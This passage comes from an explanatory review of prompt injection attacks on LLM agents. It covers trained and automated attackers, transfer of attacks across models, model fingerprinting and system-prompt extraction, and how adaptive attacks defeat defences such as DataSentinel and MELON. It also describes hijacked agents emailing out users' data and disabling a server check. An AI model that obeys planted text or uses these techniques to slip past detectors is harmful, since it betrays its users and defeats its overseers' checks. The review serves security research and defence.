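A group of ten injections has a 65% chance of containing at least one success when one injection in ten works, but a 1% chance when one in a thousand does. The untrained attacker never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two recent OpenAI models, so training directly on either of them achieved nothing.

The team solved this by training the attacker on easier targets first, moving from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.6-Luna and then to GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker then broke 45% of the AgentDyn test cases on GPT-5.6-Terra within ten tries. Without the middle stage, it broke only 1.6%. The first target also mattered. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut success on GPT-5.6-Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. An attacker needs to train on models that are hard enough for what it learns to help against the next one, and finding those models takes experiments.

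Yin and colleagues then used the finished attacker on six models it had never trained against.

| Target | Success per injection | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (trained on) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |

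The last of these has special training against injections that adapt to the defence. A stock injection from AgentDyn worked 3.6% of the time on this model and never on the other five. The trained attacker did slightly better on GPT-6-Luna than on the model it was trained against. It sees the user's request and the surrounding material and writes a new text for each case, so its success rates don't show how often one prepared email would work on a stranger's agent.

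Practice on the target still made a large difference. After further training against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker broke 82.3% of the cases within ten tries, up from 35.5%. Much of the improvement carried over to the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had reported to be more resistant. Without training on that version, the attacker broke 73.9% of cases, up from 22.0% before it practised on the older one. An attacker therefore doesn't have to start again when a provider releases a new version.

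The main value of knowing a closed model's name is probably that someone can practise attacks on it through its public interface. Someone who doesn't know that an agent runs on Muse-Spark-1.2 may have only an attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra. The difference in success rates, 82.3% against 35.5%, suggests that knowing the name adds up to 47 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, because Yin and colleagues didn't test an attacker that had the same amount of training on a different model. Even with the name hidden, the less informed attacker could still have broken more than a third of the cases.

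## Knowledge of the user, task, tools, prompts and logs

Knowing a model's name helps an attacker mainly by showing which model to practise on. The attacker can also address the model by name in the planted text and sign with the user's name, hoping the text will pass for a real request, but using the model's name this way helps much less.

### Names

In 2024, AgentDojo's developers measured how much it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model. Their standard injection poses as an important message from the user about something the agent must do first. They tested it on GPT-4o with the right names, with wrong names, and with just "the model" and "the user". Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), but only in AgentDojo's simulated bank and with an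 attacker who wanted the agent to email out the customer's personal data.

| Names in the planted text | AgentDojo, all four simulations | Alizadeh and colleagues, bank only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Getting both names right raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points in the first test and 4.1 in the second, and either difference could be chance. The main experiments in the bank had 64 combinations of user task and attacker's request, so a difference of 4.1 points would be fewer than three of them. In their tests of defences, Alizadeh and colleagues report a success rate of 7.8% for what appears to be the same attack with both names right. The rate therefore varied more between their experiments than with the names.

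Wrong guesses halved the success rate in one study and cut it by an eighth in the other. In the AgentDojo study, the right user name adds 0.3 points and a wrong one subtracts 22.6, so including a name helps on average only if the attacker is more than about 99% sure of it. In the other study, being about one-third sure is enough. In both studies, an attacker who doesn't know the names can leave them out with only a small drop in the success rate.

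### Neighbouring documents and the system prompt

An injection's position can matter too. AgentDojo found that injections worked best near the end of a tool result, where they succeeded up to 70% of the time on average against GPT-4o. But an attacker who posts one product review can't choose where it will appear when an agent summarises all the reviews.

Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, designed an attack for this situation. Their attacker controls one document and doesn't know how many others there are, what they contain, what order they come in, or the exact instruction the model receives. The attacker does know the general task, such as summarising reviews, and a few public facts, such as the product's name and category. From these, GPT-4o writes a substitute instruction s′ and a set of substitute reviews. The attack then searches for a text x that minimises

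L(x) = average of −log P(y | s′, documents in random order, x among them)

where y is the reply the attacker wants, and the average covers random selections of the substitute reviews as well as random orders. This is the same approach as averaging over possible contexts, with the order as part of the context.

Each step of the search can try only a few orderings, so a poor text may look good by luck. Wang, Jia and Gong therefore modified GCG to keep the five best texts and average each one's results over many steps. On reviews, this raised the average success rate across seven open models from 28.0% with ordinary GCG to 99.0%. Preparing the text for a single arbitrary ordering gave 90.8%.

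The attack worked just as well on other material. One planted text succeeded 98.7% of the time among six news articles and 99.6% of the time among ten Wikipedia documents, so knowing the real documents and their order could have raised the success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. The particular product also mattered little, since a text prepared for ten products worked 97.1% of the time on 90 others.

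A good guess at the instruction did help. The attack succeeded on 99.0% of attempts on reviews when the substitute instruction averaged 55 tokens, compared with 89.4% when it averaged 27. But GPT-4o could write the longer version from the type of task alone, so knowing the real wording would have added almost nothing. The result may not hold for an agent's system prompt, which can include rules about tools and untrusted text that an attacker would want to know. Attackers can sometimes get an agent to reveal that prompt.

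These success rates depended on having the target's weights. Against GPT-4o, texts prepared on five open models worked 24.0% of the time. The rate rose to 95.2% when the attacker could also see GPT-4o's token probabilities and made about 120,000 queries. The goal was also easy. An attack on the review summaries succeeded if the answer contained the word "useless", and the model didn't have to call any tools.

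### Getting past a search

Many agents search a large collection of documents and pass only a few results to the model. The search component, or retriever, converts the question and each document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Planted text has no effect unless the retriever picks it, so knowing about the retriever might seem valuable to an attacker.

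*PoisonedRAG* (2024) compares attackers with and without it. Both know the exact question that a user will ask, and both plant five texts supporting a false answer in a collection of between 2.7 and 8.8 million documents. The attacker without the retriever simply copies the question into each text. The other attacker starts from the same text and uses the retriever's gradients to replace words until the similarity score is as high as possible. These were the success rates on GPT-4, for 100 questions per collection:

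| Collection | Without the retriever | With the retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 92% | 91% |

Access to the retriever raised the attack's success rate by at most six percentage points. In one test on an older Llama model, it lowered the rate from 91% to 74%, possibly because replacing words damaged the text's meaning. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that this access improves only the part of the text meant to get it retrieved, not the part meant to persuade the model.

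Knowing the user's question helped attackers more. In tests on PaLM 2, an older Google model, leaving the question out of the planted texts cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 69% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 57% on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA it made no difference, because the retriever found nearly all the texts anyway. Even without the question, the texts were about its subject, so an attacker who didn't know the subject would presumably do much worse. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) reports that a method that ignored users' questions beat an earlier one that used them, but its attackers altered documents that were already relevant to the questions, so getting them retrieved was not the difficulty.

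Choosing a tool often works in the same way. A retriever picks a few tool descriptions from a library, and the model selects one of them. In their no-box attack, Shi and colleagues wrote the malicious description in two parts. The first describes what the tool does, in words that match five invented requests, and the second is written to make the model select it. Their 96% success rate on GPT-4o was for a library with 199 genuine tools. The rate was 85.1% for a different library of 9,650.

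In tests on a single task, a malicious description with only the first part always reached the model, but the model selected it just 5% of the time. With only the second part, the description reached the model 65% of the time and the model selected it in 63% of trials. With both parts, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with each of the four retrievers Shi and colleagues tried. The attacker needed to know what users would want a tool for, but hardly anything about how the search worked.

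### Tools judged by their descriptions

An attacker also has to know where outsiders' text can enter. Public descriptions of an agent's tools reveal much of this, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their program MCPSEC. The program has a language model guess how outside text might reach the agent through each tool, including by routes missing from the description. It then rates each route on whether an outsider can write there, whether the text arrives intact, whether the output can contain sentences, and whether anything filters it. The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server.

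MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools it examined, including 94 of the 95 vulnerable ones. Flagging 143 tools at random would have caught about 77 of the 95, so the high detection rate is partly due to how many tools it flagged. Human evaluators read the source code and judged 35 of the 143 attack scenarios (24.5%) implausible, often because the tool returned only an identifier or a count. They also ran the tools, and 104 of the 143 passed on outside text in a form that could carry an injection. An attacker who targets a wrongly flagged tool loses little, perhaps only the effort of posting one comment on a web page.

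A simpler program with the same descriptions found 81 of the 95. Most of its misses were on collaboration services, where it treated operations such as merging a code change as safe, even though strangers can write the titles of code changes and the agent may read them.

Source code would have helped an attacker rule out the false leads, but it would seldom have revealed a defence to work around, because 132 of the 143 flagged tools did not filter outside text at all. Many of the evaluators' test attacks needed only a fixed planted text.

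### Details the agent already has

An attacker often gains little from knowing exact details about a deployment, because the agent already has them and the planted text only has to refer to them. In the bank experiments, the attacker used planted text to request kinds of data, such as the customer's balance and address, and the agent filled in the values. The attacker had to supply only the request and their own email address.

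Suppose an attacker wants a company's agent to forward a supplier's latest invoice. The attacker doesn't know what the mail tool is called, how to format a call to it, or the name of the invoice file. The model has the first two in its input and can find the third with a search tool. In the earlier notation, the context c affects P(a | c, x) whether or not the attacker has seen it, so the attacker gains almost nothing by learning a fact in c that a few ordinary words could identify. This probably also helps explain why universal attacks did about as well as attacks prepared for one task. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A direct test would compare planted texts that name a tool with texts that only describe it, on agents whose tools have names that don't indicate what they do.

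However, the agent can't fill in anything until it reads the text. A retriever compares a document with the question before the model runs, so the attacker has to put the right subject matter into the document beforehand. For the same reason, the attacker in the IT-operations study had to get text into the logs without the agent's help, by trying nearly every input. Knowing more about the logs would have reduced the number of requests but not made the false diagnosis more convincing.

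### Actions that suit the task

An attacker also benefits from knowing which actions the agent will treat as normal. Generic phrases never worked against the IT-operations agents, while false diagnoses with a routine repair usually did. In the bank, requests for only the customer's password never succeeded on five of the six models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested, whereas requests for less sensitive data succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded most often when the user had asked for account information or a change to their profile or security settings, tasks that already involve personal data, and less often when the user wanted to make a payment.

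*On Task, Off Track*, from October 2026, tests this idea on current models with near-target injections, which ask for something close to what the user wanted. In one case, a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50 starting on 1 April. An unrelated injection tells the agent to change the user's password. A near-target injection asks for the payment to start on 2 April, which is merely wrong, or for a payment of 51, which counts as harmful in the benchmark. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in AgentDojo's simulations.

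| Model | Unrelated goal | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

Near-target injections succeeded more often than unrelated ones on every model, and the same was true in AgentDyn. But a near-target goal such as making a payment start a day late would not benefit a thief, and the gains for harmful goals were much smaller. The percentages imply roughly 140 test positions per model, so the increase for Claude Opus 5, from 1.5% to 2.8%, is about two cases. The success checks also differed, because a near-target injection usually counted as successful if the agent made the right tool call, whereas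 an unrelated one had to change the state of the simulation.

The benchmark doesn't measure the gain from knowing the task, because it varies the attacker's goal along with the attacker's knowledge. The model that wrote the near-target injections saw the user's request, the surrounding material and the correct next step, while the unrelated injections came from a fixed list. Measuring the gain would require comparing two attackers with the same goal, only one of whom knows the request. *On Task, Off Track* doesn't establish whether staying close to the task helps an attacker whose goal is already fixed.

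But some near-target goals would be valuable to a real attacker. In tests where models had to write the next line of a program, GPT-5.6 Sol never obeyed an unrelated instruction, but it followed at least one of three harmful near-target instructions in 49.5% of cases. One of the harmful instructions in these tests was to turn off a program's check that it is connecting to a genuine server.

Attackers can often tell from a product's description what kind of action will look normal. For example, a bank's assistant makes payments, and a repair agent installs software. It is harder to know in advance that a user will ask for a payment of 50 on 1 April, but the near-target injections were written with that knowledge.

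## Finding out by probing and repeated attempts

An attacker who doesn't know a fact about an agent can try to find it out, or can keep trying different texts until one works.

### Identifying the model

An agent's answers can reveal which model it runs on. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions an application used from its replies to as few as eight specially written questions, without knowing its system prompt. All three researchers later worked on the IT-operations study.

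Ordinary questions work too. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to name a smell, a poet, a villain and so on in one word, and counted each model's answers. Most models give the same few answers, but a model that departs from them tends to repeat itself. One that names "petrichor" as a smell, where most say "lavender", will probably name it again. To identify an unknown model, Parikh gives each candidate a score:

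score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 · V)], summed over the unknown model's answers

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to the question, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all the models. The candidate with the highest score wins. Suppose one candidate said "petrichor" in five of its eight answers, another said it in none of its eight, and V is 20. The fractions are 5.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single answer of "petrichor" makes the first candidate 51 times as likely as the second.

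The method identified the exact model 54.5% of the time from 10 answers, 78.2% from 20, and 92.5% from 40, compared with 1.1% for a random guess. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but asking more questions recovered most of the loss. The method can only identify models it has already sampled. The attacker must also be able to question the agent, which might refuse some questions, as a bank's assistant might if asked to name a poet.

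An attacker who already suspects which model is in use only needs to confirm it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check that takes about a hundred one-token answers and has an error rate below 11%. The same method identified a model's family correctly only 59.5% of the time when there was no suspected model to test.

A website owner can identify a visiting agent's model without asking the agent anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a script in web pages to record the clicks, scrolls and pauses of agents running 14 models, then trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the model and the task. The average was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred, so a short visit reveals little.

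The classifier also depended on the software that connects the model to the browser. When trained on one such program, it did little better than chance on another, but training on both restored most of its accuracy. Random delays between the agent's actions lowered its accuracy only until the team retrained it on delayed visits. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies the related problem of recognising the agent product from its network traffic and browsing behaviour.

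As Lugoloobi and colleagues point out, a malicious site that recognises a model could show its planted text only to that model. Everyone else, including an auditor using a different model, would see a harmless page.

### Extracting the system prompt

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that talks other models into revealing their system prompts. It chooses among 28 kinds of request and favours those with the highest value of

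r + √2 · √(ln N / n)

where r is the success rate of that kind of request so far, n is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts overall. The second term is large for requests the agent has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on one that happened to work. With up to 20 attempts each on 41 commercial models, the team reports success on every one.

An extraction counted as successful if different requests produced similar answers. A model could give a consistent but false account of its instructions, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that the agent recovered 41 true prompts. The team could compare one result with the real text, a prompt for part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The similarity was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

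Some of the 41 models may not have had a system prompt to reveal. The team reached them through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. When Parikh sent a one-line question through it, the bill for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models covered only 11 tokens, which suggests nobody had added a prompt.

Extraction is harder when an attacker can see only what an agent does. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked six GPT-4o agents that operate a phone, a browser or a computer. They displayed a request on a web page and read whatever the agent typed. They measured the share of the system prompt's important terms, such as roles, operations and rules, that each attack recovered. Five older methods mostly recovered none, while the team's new method recovered 4% to 77%, depending on the agent.

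In a test on chatbots, the new method recovered 50% of the important terms in the prompts, but only 15% when there was an added instruction not to reveal the prompt. The overall similarity between the extracted and real prompts fell much less, from 81% to 73%. Zheng and colleagues also found that such an instruction lowered similarity by only 6%, and concluded that it gives little protection. The chatbot results suggest that it may protect the details fairly well, and that an extracted prompt can score high on similarity without them.

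Li and colleagues also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with a later injection. On the GPT-4o chatbot, including the extracted text raised the success rate from 13.3% to 76.7%, but they changed the wording of the attack at the same time. The reworded attack succeeded 40.7% of the time even with text from an older extraction method that had recovered almost none of the important terms. It succeeded 70.7% of the time with text from another older method, which recovered 10% of those terms, and 76.7% with text from the new method, which recovered 31%. A rough idea of the prompt may therefore help an attacker nearly as much as a good copy. The injection only had to make the chatbot print a fixed phrase, so the test doesn't show how much the prompt would help someone who wants an agent to use a tool.

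### Buying a copy

Anyone who wants to attack users of a mass-market agent can buy the same product and test attacks on it. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) use this to justify giving their attacker a detailed view of the target during preparation. They note that the source code of several programming agents is public, and that Claude Code shows users its tool calls.

An attacker who buys the same agent as the victim gets the same model, system prompt, tools and filters, whether or not the attacker can read them. The attacker sees the result of every attempt, and no victim notices the failures, although the provider might. The attacker's copy lacks the victim's emails, files and requests, but these matter less if one attack text works across many of them. An agent that a company built for its own staff is not for sale, so an attacker would have to practise on an imitation.

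### Letting an AI search for attacks

Attackers can automate this trial and error. Three systems from 2026 use language models to write injections, study the results and write better ones. Mao, Qian and colleagues presented one in *Agent Hacks Agents* in July. Wang, Yin and colleagues published PIMiner in August, and Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI in November.

| | Agent Hacks Agents | PIMiner | AutoPI |
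|---|---|---|---|
| What the searcher knows | The task, the goal, the model under attack and the public tools | The user's request, the goal, the surrounding material and the model | The user's request and the goal |
| Feedback while preparing | Every step the agent takes, and whether the attack worked | The agent's output at each step | No preparation |
| Feedback during the measured attack | None | The final output, and whether the attack worked | The agent's tool calls, their results and its replies, and whether the attack worked |
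| Attempts in the measured attack | 1 per case | Up to 10 per case | Up to 529 or 601 per case |

Agent Hacks Agents looks for the reasons attacks work. Before each attempt, the system has to write down a hypothesis and what would refute it. One hypothesis was that an agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of proof, which would be refuted if the agent checked ownership. The system keeps a hypothesis after at least three confirmations and few failures. It made 28 to 100 attempts in each of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and agent software, then used what it had learned to write a single attack for each new case.

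These single attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, but rates varied widely between benchmarks. On one, where the attacker is the user and can send several messages, the rate was about 76%. On AgentDyn, where the attacker can only plant text, it was 25% with the Claude Code software and 20% with OpenAI's Codex. The paper's title refers to "production agents", but the software ran MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so these results don't apply to Claude or GPT models. When the user was the attacker, hypotheses learned on one of the three models kept 88% of their effectiveness on the others.

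PIMiner first attacks four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and saves the strategies that work in a library. For each new case, it picks the three most relevant strategies and refines its attack text over up to ten attempts. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded on 30 AgentDojo cases and on 21 cases from IPI Arena, a benchmark that grew out of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues.

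| Model | AgentDojo | IPI Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

With so few cases, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 amount to one success on each benchmark. PIMiner had practised on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, though with different cases.

AutoPI either tries 132 known ways of phrasing an injection and reworks the failures, or starts from AgentDojo's standard injection and keeps rewriting it. The language model that writes the injections also diagnoses why earlier ones failed. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the first approach broke 42.9% of AgentDojo's cases and the second broke 68.2%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, each approach broke 6 of 97 cases (6.2%). The standard injection alone had broken four cases at the first attempt, so hundreds of further attempts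 per case added only two. Damianakis and Psounis did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because of the cost.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If every attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once 91% of the time. But the average would also be 4.7% if 30% of cases were vulnerable, with a success rate of 15.7% per attempt, and the other 70% couldn't be broken at all. After 50 attempts on each case, the attacker would then have broken almost all of the vulnerable cases and none of the rest, so the overall success rate would level off at 30%.

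The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan measured success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The table compares these figures with three calculations, one assuming independent attempts and two assuming different shares of vulnerable cases.

| Attempts | Independent | 30% vulnerable | 63% vulnerable | Measured |
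|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 24.5% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| 50 | 91.0% | 30.0% | 61.7% | not reported |
| 100 | 99.2% | 30.0% | 63.0% | 63% |

The calculation with 63% of cases vulnerable fits the measurements well, but it uses the measured values for one and a hundred attempts, so only the figure for ten attempts tests it. Three measurements also can't show whether the remaining 37% of cases are safe or much harder to break.

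Levelling off protects a single agent in a single situation, but does much less against an attacker who spreads attempts across many agents. If 50 agents in unrelated situations each read one planted text, each has a 4.7% chance of obeying it, and the chance that at least one does is again 91%. This holds even if 70% of the situations are completely safe, because the attacker needs only one agent in the remaining situations to obey.

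### Figures from the laboratories

Attack success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026. Attacks on the model in a programming environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would have been enough to reach 99%, so here too some cases were much harder to break than others.

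VentureBeat reports that single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.8 in a programming environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rate for Opus 4.6 was zero, but the later test may have used stronger attacks.

Opus 5 did much better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. With that sample size, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

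A low success rate after many attempts may not mean that the remaining cases are safe. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which an attacker free to use any technique broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to disguising the planted text as a new turn in the conversation broke 64%. The first attacker could have used that technique too, so its search missed many weaknesses.

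### Attackers who never learn the outcome

Someone who plants text on a web page may never find out which agents read it or what they did. AutoPI's results depend on feedback that such a person lacks, because it rewrites its texts based on the agent's tool calls. PIMiner uses less feedback, but it still requires a report of whether each attempt worked. The laboratories' tests can also give the attacker feedback that such a person would lack. Damianakis and Psounis call AutoPI's attacker "permissive", a term they take from Anthropic's account of its own tests on Claude Opus 5.5.

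The single attacks from Agent Hacks Agents needed no feedback from the case under attack. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on a series of increasingly resistant models, and it needs no feedback either, because it writes all its texts for a case in advance. In the AutoPI study, this attacker succeeded in 42.6% of AgentDojo's cases on Qwen3.6-35B with its first text and 84.1% within 41 texts. PIMiner succeeded in 57.3% and AutoPI in 68.2% with a similar amount of computation or less, although both could learn from their failures. Practice on other models evidently more than made up for the lack of feedback from this one. However, both methods had seen the user's request, which someone who plants a web page usually hasn't.

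Each failed attempt also risks discovery. A user may notice a strange sentence in an email, or the agent may report it. Probing carries the same risk because a long series of odd questions stands out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that evidence too weak to raise suspicion in one message can accumulate over a conversation.

The risk is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the defender notices each failure with probability d and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is

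s / (s + (1 − s) · d)

If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success (s), an attacker whose failures go unnoticed will succeed eventually. The chance of succeeding before being noticed is 83% if the defender notices one failure in a hundred, and 50% if the defender notices one in twenty. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so they overstate the chances of an attacker facing a case that can't be broken. An attacker can raise s by practising on a bought copy before making any attempt on the target.

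## Defences that depend on a secret

Attackers can learn much of an agent's design by probing it or buying a copy, so researchers have looked for secrets that, like a cipher's key, the defender could replace if they leaked. They have tried hiding a word, a second task, or the markers around untrusted text.

### A hidden word

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, described a detector that checks outside text before the agent's own model reads it. Each check has three steps:

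1. The software picks a random word, such as a string of seven letters.
2. It tells a separate model, the detector, to repeat that word once and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text.
3. If the word is missing from the detector's answer, the software assumes that the detector obeyed an instruction in the text, and blocks it. If the word is there, the text goes on to the agent.

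The check works best with a detector that is easy to distract, so Liu and colleagues trained a small model to be more vulnerable to injection than usual. They alternated between searching for injections that would fool the main model without stopping the detector from repeating the secret word and adjusting the detector to catch them. In their tests, the finished detector missed at most 7% of injections and raised almost no false alarms.

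The attacker is assumed to know the design, the wording of the instruction and the weights of both models, and to lack only the secret word. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. The word is seven random letters, which gives about 8 billion possibilities, and the software can pick a new one for every check.

### A second run

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, looked at what an agent does instead of what it reads. A hijacked agent acts on the planted text, so it should do much the same thing whatever its user asked for. MELON tests for this at each step of a task:

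1. The agent reads a tool result and proposes its next tool call, which the software holds back.
2. The software runs the same model again on all the tool results so far. It leaves out the user's request and gives the model a substitute task, which is to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It adds any tool calls from this second run to a list that it keeps until the task ends.
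4. It compares the agent's proposed call with every call on the list, and stops the agent if any of them is similar enough.

Suppose the bookshop's newsletter contains planted text telling the agent to send a copy of the user's other emails. A hijacked agent proposes sending them, and so does the second run, which has never seen the user's request. If the user had asked the agent to email a colleague, the second run would have no reason to propose that message. The software keeps a list of the second run's proposals because that run may obey the planted text at once, while the agent first does part of the user's task.

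On GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four stock attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. It needed about twice as many model calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed without any attack fell from 80% to 68%. The wording of the substitute task hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues tried five versions, including translation and grammar checking, and the strongest stock attack succeeded between 0.95% and 1.43% of the time. But none of the stock attacks was designed to get around a second run.

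### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on DataSentinel, MELON and ten other defences. Earlier tests of most of the twelve had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests used fixed lists of known attacks or general search methods that weren't tailored to the defence.

The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and attacks written by people. They chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence, so they didn't test every defence against all four.

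The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds optimised wording to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. The evolutionary search reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign. The table shows the evolutionary search's results for seven other defences, on 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each. A case counts as broken if any attempt worked. The first column of figures is for AgentDojo's standard injection.

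| Defence | Standard injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% |
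| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results as attack success above 90% against most of the defences. That is accurate for Gemini and Llama, but no defence on GPT-5 Mini was beaten that often, mainly because the model was harder to attack even without a defence. PIGuard helped most on Gemini and Llama, but it cut the share of tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The search also had access to the agent's output after every attempt.

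The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which model they faced or that it might have a defence. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the humans, because it compares the results of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions also failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded in any of the contest's six model settings. But the people who succeeded beat defences they had not been told about, so attackers with good feedback may not need to know what is protecting an agent.

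### What it was worth to hide MELON

Nasr and colleagues also attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with a search that had no information about the defence, and it broke 76% of the cases. When they gave the search full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it broke 95%. The gain was 19 percentage points, though with 80 cases, chance could move that figure by about ten points either way. The experiment is one of the few published comparisons that change the attacker's knowledge while keeping the model and search method the same.

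Without a defence, the same search broke every case on Llama. MELON lowered the attack's success rate by 24 points, to about three cases in four, when the attacker didn't know about it, and by 5 points when the attacker did. About four-fifths of its protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

The uninformed search succeeded by luck. Some of the texts it tried caused the harmful tool call only when the model also had the user's request, so the second run gave no warning. The informed search targeted such texts and soon produced instructions that depended on which task the model was doing.

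Zhu and colleagues had proposed a way to strengthen MELON by running many substitute tasks and averaging the results. Suppose the calls in a hijacked run have an average similarity of 0.7 to those in the substitute runs, and the software stops the agent above 0.5. If n substitutes give independent results, the chance of missing the attack is at most

e^(−2n · (0.7 − 0.5)²)

which is about 0.03% for 100 substitutes. The calculation holds only while the average stays at 0.7. A text that takes effect only for the user's real task brings the similarity close to zero for all the substitutes at once. Choosing the substitutes at random and keeping them secret would not help either, because the attacker doesn't need to know what they are.

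### Why the hidden word did not help

Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with planted text that made a model sort messages into spam and normal when its instructions were to judge their sentiment, or the reverse. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacking model was given the method section of the DataSentinel paper, and its training rewarded texts that left the detector likely to repeat the secret word. The resulting texts presented the attacker's task as a way of carrying out the original one. Nothing in them competed with the detector's own instruction, so it repeated the word and the software let them through.

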